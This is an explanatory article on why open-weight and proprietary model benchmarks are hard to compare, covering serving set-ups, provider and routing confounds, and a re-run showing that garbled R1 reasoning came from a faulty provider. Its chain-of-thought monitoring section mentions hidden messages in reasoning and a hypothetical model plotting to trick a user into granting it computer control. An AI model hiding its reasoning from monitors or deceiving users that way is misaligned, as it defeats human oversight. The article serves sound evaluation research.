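# Comparability problems when benchmarking open-weight models against proprietary APIs

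## What is being compared when an open-weight model is set beside a proprietary one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a proprietary model withholds the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through services the developer controls or licenses. They usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a hosted model and receive its replies.

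In multi-developer behavioural studies, researchers often give open-weight and proprietary models the same test and compare how often each model shows a behaviour such as deceiving a user, refusing a request, helping with misuse or cheating on a task. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Another model judged whether each response broke a principle of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the proprietary models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones.

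Nakao and Takemoto reached the 26 proprietary models through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran the 46 open-weight models locally. The two groups differed in their weights and in everything else used to run them, so those 49 points may not reflect the models alone.

### How a prompt becomes a reply

Software first collects the user's message, any earlier turns and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. A chat template then joins these messages into one text, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

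The model uses the sequence of tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Sampling settings control the draw. Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens. Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the answer, and a hybrid model can reply with or without one. Some services also run a separate filter on the prompt or the reply.

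Tests of agents add another layer, the scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. The scaffold carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back as new input, so a single task can run the whole chain many times.

Control over these steps depends on where the model runs. A researcher with enough hardware can run an open-weight model directly using an inference engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that loads the weights and generates text. Otherwise the researcher pays an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and sells access.

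| Step | Open-weight, researcher's hardware | Open-weight, inference provider | Proprietary, developer's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and numerical precision | Researcher | Provider | Developer |
| System prompt | Researcher | Researcher; provider may add text | Researcher; developer may add text |
| Chat template | Researcher, starting from the published one | Provider | Developer, out of sight |
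| Sampling settings | Researcher | Researcher, within the provider's limits | Researcher, within the developer's limits |
| Reasoning trace | Fully visible | Visible if the provider passes it on | Often summarised or encrypted |
| Outside filters | None unless the researcher adds one | Provider's choice | Developer's choice |
| Scaffold | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, except for tools the developer hosts |

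*Model Providers*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software Inspect, records two of the limits in the last column: Anthropic stopped accepting temperature, top-p and top-k with an API version of October 2026, and OpenAI returns reasoning content in encrypted form. By contrast, an Inspect user with a local copy of an open-weight model can replace the chat template, send an exact sequence of token numbers and save the model's internal activations.

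However, few laboratories can run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's official guide to Kimi K2 lists 16 data-centre GPUs as the smallest deployment for one standard configuration (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). The middle column of the table describes the usual case for models of that size.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but declines to do so has the capability without the propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety score and its standing on a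 popular ranking of general ability, so a capability ranking is a poor guide to a behavioural one.

A faulty set-up affects measurements of capabilities and propensities differently. On a mathematics test, most faults lower the score, so the best score obtained under a fair procedure is a lower bound on what the model can do. Propensity measurements give no such bound, because a fault can push the result either way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models a propensity as having an "ideal band", with both excess and deficiency doing harm. If a reply breaks off early, for example, a mathematics grader marks it wrong, but a deception grader may mark it honest because the false statement would have come later.

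### The hosted model as a service object

If the thing under test is more than a set of weights, a study needs some way to describe it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose that the unit should be a "service object", which they write as

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t).

An endpoint is one model as served by one provider at one address. On a fixed date, it is described by eight variables: the model variant v; the provider p; the protocol π, which is the form in which requests, tool calls and errors are exchanged; the amount of text W that the service accepts as context; the price C; the distribution L of delay and speed; the reliability R, including how well a client can recover from errors; and the time of measurement t.

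Five of the eight parts can bear directly on behaviour:

- **Variant.** A name may cover several sets of weights, or weights with different abilities. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max lacks the image input and the million-token context.
- **Provider.** Li and colleagues list several things a provider may do under an unchanged model name, among them lowering the numerical precision (quantization), fine-tuning the model, adding safety layers and rewriting prompts.
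- **Protocol.** An agent whose tool calls arrive malformed will act differently from one whose calls go through.
- **Context.** A long task may not fit, or may lose its early instructions.
- **Time.** DeepSeek retired the name deepseek-v4-flash on 10 September 2026, and UK AISI warns that requests for it have since gone to the newer V4.1 Flash.

Price does not affect the text of a reply, although it may influence which provider a researcher picks. Speed and reliability affect scores indirectly when a study counts a timeout or an empty response as the model's answer.

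Li and colleagues built their definition for buyers of hosted models, and this shows in its lack of separate entries for numerical precision and sampling settings. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque security lab describe a "served model instance" by model family, checkpoint (the exact released version of the weights), precision, decoding and serving parameters, and API semantics such as the format of tool calls. That list suits a behavioural study better because every item can alter the reply. A study of refusals also needs separate entries for hidden system prompts and outside filters, which neither list has.

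Both papers also hold that a model's name settles little. Wu and colleagues call the names in hosted APIs claims, as opposed to cryptographic proof of what is running. Li and colleagues separate three levels at which one can speak of "the same model": the checkpoint, the named variant and the family. A provider's label is evidence for the variant at most. (Several of the authors belong to the team behind AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. That conflict of interest bears on their estimates of what routing saves more than on the definition.)

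### The gap formula

The core problem fits on one line:

**measured gap = gap between the models + difference in the effects of their set-ups**

To make this exact, choose some reference conditions and let b be the rate at which a model shows the behaviour under them. Let e be the amount by which the set-up actually used shifts that rate. With O for the open-weight model and P for the proprietary one,

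(b_O + e_O) − (b_P + e_P) = (b_O − b_P) + (e_O − e_P).

In a hypothetical example, a study finds that an open-weight model deceives users in 30% of runs and a proprietary model in 18%. Under the reference conditions, the rates would have been 22% and 20%. The open-weight model's provider used an outdated chat template, which raised that model's rate by 8 points. The proprietary developer put a hidden instruction about honesty before every conversation, which lowered that model's rate by 2 points. Of the 12-point gap the study measured, 2 points come from the models and 10 from the set-ups. If the two shifts had gone the other way, the study would have measured 14% and 22% and ranked the models in the wrong order.

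The researcher in this example sees only the 30 and the 18. Repeating the test a thousand times would shrink the random error, which the formula leaves out, but would not change the 10 points. The set-up is a confound, a difference that could explain a result credited to the model.

Matching the settings does not by itself remove the second term, which disappears only when the effects are equal, because the same setting can affect two models differently. Nakao and Takemoto turned extended reasoning off wherever they could, to make the models more alike, but this may well disrupt a model trained to reason at length more than one that was not. They also could not match every setting, because Google's Gemini Pro models do not let users turn thinking off and GPT-5 takes no temperature setting. Those models ran at their defaults, while the others ran at temperature zero.

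It is unknown how much of the 49-point gap comes from such differences. Nakao and Takemoto tested one part of the set-up separately. When they added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompt and to each instruction for the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the mean rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. But they reached each model by only one route and under one reasoning setting, so the effects of route and reasoning setting cannot be estimated from their data. The set-ups probably account for the smaller part of the gap. One proprietary model, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3% through OpenAI's API, so API access alone does not produce a low rate. The first term of the formula could also account for much of the gap, because the open-weight group included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and smaller and older open-weight models did worse.

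### An uneven pair

The set-up effect for the open-weight model, e_O, is easier to study than the one for the proprietary model, e_P. Many providers typically serve the same open-weight model. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 providers in AI Ping's data for the last quarter of 2025 offered at least one DeepSeek model. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several providers, so a single test run may use several endpoints without the researcher choosing any of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, calls the provider the biggest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open models. But researchers can measure this effect because the weights are public. Anyone with the hardware can build a reference deployment, a copy of the official weights run as the developer recommends, and compare endpoints with it. The developer's own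 API can serve as a cheaper reference, although Epoch AI notes that evaluators with private test questions may avoid it because its data protection is often weaker than a third party's.

A proprietary model is available through few services, typically the developer's API and a handful of licensed clouds. Results vary less across providers simply because there are fewer of them. But outsiders cannot run the weights without the service, so they cannot measure e_P as a whole. They can vary only the settings the developer exposes.

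Anyone who uses a proprietary model through its developer's API gets it together with the developer's filters and hidden instructions. A comparison of what users will encounter should therefore include these, and should also test the open-weight model as a particular service that people use, with whatever filters come with it. If the question is instead what each developer's training produced, the filters on the proprietary side obscure the answer, and researchers cannot remove them. A common design, used in Nakao and Takemoto's study, mixes the two questions by comparing bare weights on the researcher's machine with a finished service. Running open-weight models locally is routine in safety testing. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety, security and privacy, also ran them in local containers, using vLLM.

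### Chinese and open-weight are separate properties

Many of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, and the best-known proprietary ones are American, so reports tend to conflate the comparison between open-weight and proprietary models with the one between Chinese and American models. By late 2026, both countries had prominent models of each kind.

| | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
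| **Chinese** | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen4-Max |
| **Not Chinese** | gpt-oss, Mistral Large 4, Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 but, unlike with earlier Qwen flagships, did not release its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Developers use it through Alibaba's API and apps. Meanwhile, OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, Mistral lists its Large 4 as open-weight, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

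Suppose Chinese origin shifts a model's score on some behaviour by c points and open weights shift it by o points. A study that compares only Chinese open-weight models with American proprietary ones measures c + o, and collecting more data from those two groups will not separate the effects. Adding American open-weight models makes this possible. The difference between them and the American proprietary models gives o, and the difference between them and the Chinese open-weight models gives c. Adding a Chinese proprietary model then lets researchers check whether open weights have the same effect in both countries. With only one or two developers in each group, though, an apparent country effect may just reflect one company's habits. Some major 2025 studies tested no Chinese models, so they could not measure a country effect.

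Published comparisons cover some combinations of openness and country. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a model with Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder, which are all open-weight but come from two countries, so openness stays fixed while country varies. Nakao and Takemoto cover three combinations but include no Chinese proprietary model. Among their open-weight models, those built on Meta's Llama had a mean violation rate of 80.7%, against 63.4% for Alibaba's Qwen family, so Chinese models do not account for the high open-weight rate. Google's open-weight Gemma family had a mean rate of 64.4%, against 28.0% for its proprietary Gemini models. That comparison holds the developer fixed, but not model size or how the researchers accessed the models.

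## How much do results depend on which company serves the model?

At worst, the choice of inference provider halves an open-weight model's score. But in the most thorough current measurements, most endpoints score within about 5% of a reference deployment, and a few score a fifth to a third below it. Researchers don't know which group an endpoint belongs to unless they check it.

### Epoch AI's provider experiment

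Epoch AI ran five open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, a large Qwen3 model and two versions of Kimi K2) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. For each model, it changed only the provider. It averaged four runs per provider and retried failed requests up to three times. If a request still failed, the question counted as wrong.

Every model's score depended to some extent on the provider. The results for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, covered 15 providers. The model scored about 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, because a model that gets 80% of 198 questions right has a standard error of about 3 points in a single run.

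Some of the gap comes from counting errors as wrong answers. Epoch AI does not put a number on this part, and reports only that rate limits affected some providers' scores substantially. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what it would take. If an endpoint answers correctly in a share a of the replies that arrive, and a share f of requests never succeeds, its score is

a × (1 − f).

If a model would otherwise score 80%, the endpoint would have to lose more than half of its requests to score below 40%. Mancer may have lost that many, because it both rejected requests and returned empty or truncated replies. For AtlasCloud, Epoch AI mentions only empty or truncated replies. A grader would normally mark those wrong regardless of the rule for scoring errors, so the rule probably explains less of AtlasCloud's low score.

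The model scored about 80% when Epoch AI used Fireworks's own API, but requests sent through OpenRouter to Fireworks ran into rate limits and returned empty or cut-off responses. Fireworks was presumably running the same weights both times, so the problem was in how requests and responses were delivered.

On its public benchmark pages, Epoch AI reruns failed requests until practically none are left, rather than scoring errors this way. The 40-point gap therefore shows what could happen in a careless study, and it overstates how much the providers' completed answers differ.

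### How an endpoint loses or spoils a reply

Rate limits were the main problem Epoch AI saw with GLM-4.6 over OpenRouter, and they occurred at six providers. A provider that is short of capacity rejects requests above a certain rate. A rejected request may succeed a minute later, so a study can usually remove the error by waiting and retrying.

**Empty and cut-off replies** are harder to catch, because the software that collects the results may record them as normal. At AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter), some replies stopped before reaching the length limit. Such failures lower the score on a science test, but they can make the model look safer on a refusal test, because a crude grader may count an empty reply as a refusal.

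**Output limits** cut replies short more consistently. SiliconFlow, Cerebras and one other provider stopped at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Other providers set limits that were too low for the task. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI dropped the providers that allowed less. The reasoning trace counts towards the limit, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer.

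Only a few replies exceeded the ten-minute time limit. In rare cases, a model repeated part of its text until it reached the maximum length. Counting such cases as wrong penalises slow hardware, but leaving them out may make the test easier, because hard questions tend to need the longest replies.

**Immature support for new models** causes many of these faults. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was then new, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. gpt-oss-120b had the same problem after its release in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, reports an early comparison on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 32 runs per provider. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, Microsoft Azure had 80.0%, and CompactifAI, a service that offers compressed versions of models, had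 36.7%.

A Microsoft employee traced Azure's result to an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort. Five days after Willison's first post, Azure had caught up with the leaders. OpenRouter describes the spread between providers for this model as huge in the first week and narrow a month later. Behavioural studies are especially exposed to this problem because researchers often want to test a model soon after its release.

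### Measuring endpoints against a reference deployment

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and the services that host them, began publishing comparisons of endpoints with reference deployments on 4 August 2026 as its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs each reference on its own hardware and publishes the commands it used. It then gives the reference deployment and every endpoint the same three tests:

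- **Tool calling:** 500 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.
- **Reasoning:** 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions.
- **Long-context recall:** 25 questions, each on documents of about 100,000 tokens in total.

If an endpoint scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ on these tests and the reference scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, the index is

E = 100 × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3.

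A score of 100% means that the endpoint matches the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* repeats each test 3, 10 or 25 times, depending on the test, and computes a 95% confidence interval that combines the uncertainty of the endpoint and reference runs. An endpoint is at parity if this interval includes 100%, which means that the tests found no clear difference. An endpoint with erratic results has a wider interval, so it can reach parity more easily than a steady one with the same average.

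At launch, gpt-oss-120b's results differed most clearly between providers in tool calling, where some endpoints scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. A model writes a tool call as text in a format it learned in training, and the provider's software must recognise it and convert it into a structured request. If this conversion fails, the tool never runs. In a test of dangerous tool use such as PropensityBench, lost calls could make the model look safer than it is.

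The average can hide such a fault. An endpoint that scores 22% on tool calling, which is 59% of the reference score, would still have an index of 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. Researchers who plan to test agents should therefore check the tool-calling score separately.

GLM-5.2 scored lower on some endpoints because their output limits cut it off before it finished reasoning. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on the reasoning test. For both gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Token counts are easy to log, so they can help detect low-scoring endpoints early.

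Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, were at parity with the reference deployment, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. So a model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily lose accuracy when third parties serve it. The current methodology no longer lists a reference deployment for V4 Pro, so this finding applies only to August 2026.

By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gave scores for 25 endpoints of GLM-5.2's successor. Twenty-two scored between 95% and 99% of the reference, and the other three scored 77%, 73% and 67%. Price was a poor guide to accuracy. The endpoint at 67% was the most expensive, at $34.52 per task on Artificial Analysis' standard set of tests, while the cheapest cost $0.45 and scored 96%.

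Scores for gpt-oss-120b vary more, even though providers had had over a year to learn to serve it correctly. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts ten of 15 providers at 97% or more, three between 90% and 93%, Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. The table compares some of these scores with the early AIME results and scores from the index's first version, as given in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*.

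| Provider of gpt-oss-120b | AIME median, 15 Aug 2025 | AIME median, 20 Aug 2025 | Index, first version | Index, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 101% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 93% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 86% | 90% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 87% | 92% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 72% | 78% |

The AIME columns give plain scores and the index columns give percentages of the reference, so only the order of the providers can be compared between them. Amazon went from the bottom to the top, while Google Vertex stayed low throughout. So faults in new deployments often disappear within weeks, but some providers remain well below the reference long after a model's release. The small rises between the two index versions may not be real improvements, because 11 of the 12 providers with a score in both versions went up,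 and Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys and changed the grader for the long-context test between the two versions.

The same page shows that a low error rate doesn't prove accuracy. Google Vertex had the lowest index but failed 0.0% of requests in the company's speed and reliability tests, so a study that only checked for error messages would miss the problem. DeepInfra failed 31.6% of requests but reached 98% of the reference when it did reply. If a study made one attempt per question and counted errors as wrong, DeepInfra's score could fall by about a third. Three retries would reduce the loss to about 1% if failures were independent, but they often come in bursts, so the real loss would probably be larger.

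All three tests in the index measure capabilities. A provider could pass all of them and still change how often the model refuses, for example by adding a safety filter or a system prompt. Matching a reference on the index makes a faulty deployment less likely, but a study of refusals or deception needs its own comparison with a reference.

### Different answers from the same provider

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, a task in which the model only has to choose a label. They classified each sentence 100 times at a temperature of zero, using eight models and 33 providers. At this setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should always give the same label.

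In practice, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. Higton and colleagues also served five model configurations on their own hardware, and those results were perfectly reproducible.

The lower figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single deviation in 100 attempts is enough to disqualify a sentence. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing an unusual label, only about 37% of sentences would get the same label every time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An average deviation rate of 1.3% would lower that to about 26% if deviations were spread evenly, though real deviations probably cluster in ambiguous sentences. The overall share of sentences with a given label could therefore be quite stable even where individual labels are not.

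Higton and colleagues split the variation into two parts:

**total variance = average variance within providers + variance between providers' averages**

For five of the eight models, most of the variance was within providers, so sending every request to one provider would have removed less than half of that variance.

Rounding differences are part of the explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of requests processed together, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's output. These factors affect the order in which computers add numbers, and because computers round the results, a different order can produce a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can determine which one the model chooses, and this choice affects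 the rest of the output. On a shared service, the number of requests processed together depends on what other customers are doing.

A provider may also run more than one version of a model. In the index's first version, DeepInfra's standard endpoint for gpt-oss-120b scored 97% of the reference and its faster "Turbo" endpoint scored 84%, so the company's name alone would not identify which endpoint was tested.

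In a study of model behaviour, variation between providers is often more harmful than random variation within one provider, even when it is smaller. Random variation averages out over many requests, as long as the provider does not change its set-up, but a consistent fault at one provider shifts the result in the same direction every time.

### How routing can create a false effect

When requests go through a router, differences between endpoints become a source of variation between runs. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a default system that scores each provider on price, speed, rate limits, reliability and the quality of its tool calls. The best-scoring providers share most of the traffic, and the system picks one at random for each request. Their shares depend on recent traffic and can change within minutes. If a request fails, the system retries it with one of the remaining providers.

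OpenRouter has also described an older rule that weighted providers by the inverse square of their price. A provider that charged $1 was about nine times as likely to come first as one that charged $3. Studies that relied on this rule probably drew most of their data from the cheapest endpoints that were working at the time.

Many experiments compare a baseline run with a test run, for example to find out whether a model cheats more when it is under pressure. Suppose that a model cheats in 20% of tasks on endpoint A and in 40% on endpoint B, which has a fault, and that pressure makes no difference at all. In the baseline run, the router sends 80% of requests to A. By the time of the test run, A has become slower and receives only 30%. The expected results are

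baseline: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

test: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%.

The study finds that pressure increases cheating by 10 points. In general, if endpoint j has a rate of rⱼ and its share of requests changes from wⱼ to wⱼ′, the false effect is the sum of (wⱼ′ − wⱼ) × rⱼ over all endpoints. Running more tasks does not reduce this effect. With 100 tasks in each run, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and a careful author might dismiss the result as noise. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the false effect would look certain.

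Running the two conditions at the same time, in random order, would remove this error if the requests were otherwise alike. Often they are not, because the experimental condition itself can change which provider receives the request. When a request includes tools, OpenRouter prefers providers known to support them, and when it specifies an output length, OpenRouter uses only providers that allow that length. A comparison of a model with and without tools may therefore also compare two groups of providers.

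Routing can also affect which settings are applied. By default, OpenRouter can send a request to a provider that does not support one of its parameters, and the provider then ignores that parameter. In long conversations, OpenRouter keeps to one provider only while that provider still has the earlier text in its cache. If an agent waits a long time for a tool to finish, the cache may expire and another provider may take over mid-task.

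Researchers can prevent most of this. OpenRouter lets them name an exact endpoint, forbid fallbacks to other providers and require support for every parameter. They need to name the endpoint because the company's name alone matches all of its endpoints, including any turbo version. With fallbacks off, more requests will fail and researchers will have to rerun them. Fixing the endpoint keeps the baseline and the test on the same service, but it doesn't remove the variation within a provider that Higton and colleagues found, and a consistent fault at that endpoint will affect the whole study.

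### Serving faults in proprietary APIs

Developers of proprietary models make serving mistakes too. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident report on the best-documented case, describes a bug that lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater impact from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality on purpose, whether because of demand or for other reasons.

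Anthropic identified three bugs in its later technical report, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the effects: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker responses more often than it should have. Anthropic also admitted that it took too long to notice the problems.

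A study that tested Claude Sonnet 4 in those weeks may contain affected replies. The researchers would have had little chance of noticing, because they had no reference deployment to compare with and the model's name stayed the same.

The effect of faulty replies depends on the type of test. If each item needs one reply and 1% of replies are faulty, the measured rate can be off by at most 1 percentage point. But an agent may call the model 50 times in one task. If faults occur at random, about 39% of tasks would include at least one faulty reply (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Not every faulty reply would change the outcome, but a fault rate that hardly affects a questionnaire could considerably affect a test of agents. The 1% is an illustration, because the incident report gives no figure for the "small percentage".

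Proprietary models also differ between hosts. Claude is available through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex, but Anthropic's incident report covers only its own services. The blogger smitchaudhary, summarising the technical report, writes that the misrouting affected the three hosts to very different degrees and that each host processes requests with different code. This account is second-hand, and public measurements of Claude on different clouds are much scarcer than those of open-weight models. Researchers who use Claude through Bedrock should report that, as they would report the provider of an open-weight model.

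The API format can affect a model's score even on the developer's own service. For convenience, many studies send all their requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which most providers accept. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features in this format. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark when researchers use its newer Responses API instead. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API format and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers. Using one format for every model can therefore put some models at a large disadvantage.

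## Can a faulty deployment produce a false safety finding?

A faulty deployment has produced a false safety finding at least once. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek's R1 model often reasoned in unreadable text. In 2026 another researcher ran the same test through a different inference provider, and the effect disappeared.

Jose (2025) measured how readable the reasoning traces of 14 models were (*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*). R1, its less polished predecessor R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. The problem got worse on harder questions. Claude models were notably more legible. Accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut the reasoning off where it became hard to read, which suggested that the unreadable text helped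 the models answer correctly. Jose considered several explanations, including hidden messages (steganography), leftover habits that serve no purpose, and side effects of training.

These results mattered because many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that plans to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. On a hard enough task, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, so a monitor should be able to find such a plan in the trace. Monitoring fails if the model can reason in text that nobody understands. Jose's results suggested that open-weight models from two Chinese developers already did this, most often on the hard questions where monitoring is most useful.

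### The same test with another provider

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively through OpenRouter and usually found its reasoning fluent. To nostalgebraist, the garbled examples in Jose's paper looked more like the output of badly configured servers. The researcher calls such output "token soup" because it reads almost as if the software had picked each token at random from the model's vocabulary.

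In April 2026, nostalgebraist reran Jose's published code for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond without the answer choices and sampling three replies to each. GPT-4o then scored every reasoning trace for illegibility. Jose's configuration had allowed two providers, Targon and Nebius, but his logs show that every request went to Targon.

Neither company still offered R1 through OpenRouter, which left Novita and Azure. nostalgebraist first used both, but Azure often returned empty final answers, apparently because the model reached a token limit while still reasoning. The final comparison therefore used only Novita. Dropping a provider after seeing its output is a judgement call, but the reason here was missing answers, not legibility.

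| | Targon, Jose's stored data | Novita, re-run | Printed in Jose's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% | 70% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% | 45% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% | 29.4% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% | – |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% | – |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% | – |

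nostalgebraist could not work out why the shares printed in the paper differ from those in the stored data, but both sets are far above Novita's. No Novita trace scored above 5. GPT-4o's complaints about the few that reached 5 concerned repetition, convoluted explanations and dense chemical notation, which are ordinary faults in a long attempt at a chemistry problem.

### Which deployment was faulty?

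The legibility scores alone cannot show which deployment was closer to the original R1, because Novita could have been running an altered copy that happened to write tidier text. Accuracy is more informative, because a fault that disrupts a model's calculations will rarely make it better at hard science questions. The more accurate deployment is therefore probably closer to the original. The alternative is that Novita was secretly running a better model under R1's name, which nostalgebraist thought far-fetched.

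The rise in correct answers is weak evidence by itself. With about 300 replies per provider, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, as large as the difference. The fall in incorrect answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is about three standard errors and much harder to put down to chance. (Both figures treat the replies as independent, which is only roughly true when each question is asked three times.)

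The errors were also concentrated where the text was garbled. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 led to incorrect answers. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged at least 7, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. These questions were hard for both deployments, but only Targon's produced gibberish. The 30-point gap probably overstates the difference between them, because nostalgebraist selected the questions by Targon's worst output, and a second Targon run might have made somewhat fewer errors.

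A second attempt to reproduce the R1 result also failed. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another post from April 2026, describes a run of Jose's code in which the worst trace scored 5 and contained no garbled text. The post also reports that GPT-4o gave Jose's old traces largely the same scores when it graded them again, so a change in the grader does not explain the difference. But both re-runs used Novita, so they test only one deployment.

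Emmons and colleagues provide separate evidence from a study in which a Gemini model graded the reasoning of five models on GPQA Diamond and other difficult tests. R1 received 99.2% of the maximum score for legibility, and no trace from any of the five models scored below the middle of the scale. They graded only traces that led to correct answers, a filter that would have removed much, but not all, of the gibberish in Jose's data. Of his 60 worst traces, 18 led to at least partially correct answers, and these were about a tenth of all his traces that did so. If Emmons and colleagues had used a deployment like Targon's, their results should have included some garbled traces.

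Testing an official copy of R1 could have settled whether Targon's deployment was faulty, but DeepSeek no longer offers the model through its API. The conclusion that the deployment was faulty is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

Nobody has established what went wrong. A sampling error is possible, because Jose recalled that a low temperature reduced the illegible text. The inference engine can also matter, since *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) finds that engines' hidden default settings and rounding differences can change a whole chain of thought. A changed chain of thought can still be readable, however, so rounding differences alone seem unlikely to have garbled the text this badly.

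### What Jose conceded and what he defended

In a reply to nostalgebraist, Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" evidence that bad inference set-ups had contaminated his results. He accepted that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he had relied on OpenRouter's labels when he should have run capability tests on several providers to see which was serving R1 properly. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had given some legible traces high scores for being hard to follow, but he thought this was a smaller problem.

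Jose still argued that unreadable reasoning can help a model, since garbled text may be worse than clear reasoning but better than none. If a model can use text that its monitors cannot read, he argued, that is a concern even when clear text would have worked better. He pointed to an experiment in the paper, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, in which legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall. Clearer reasoning went with better answers on many questions and with worse answers on many others.

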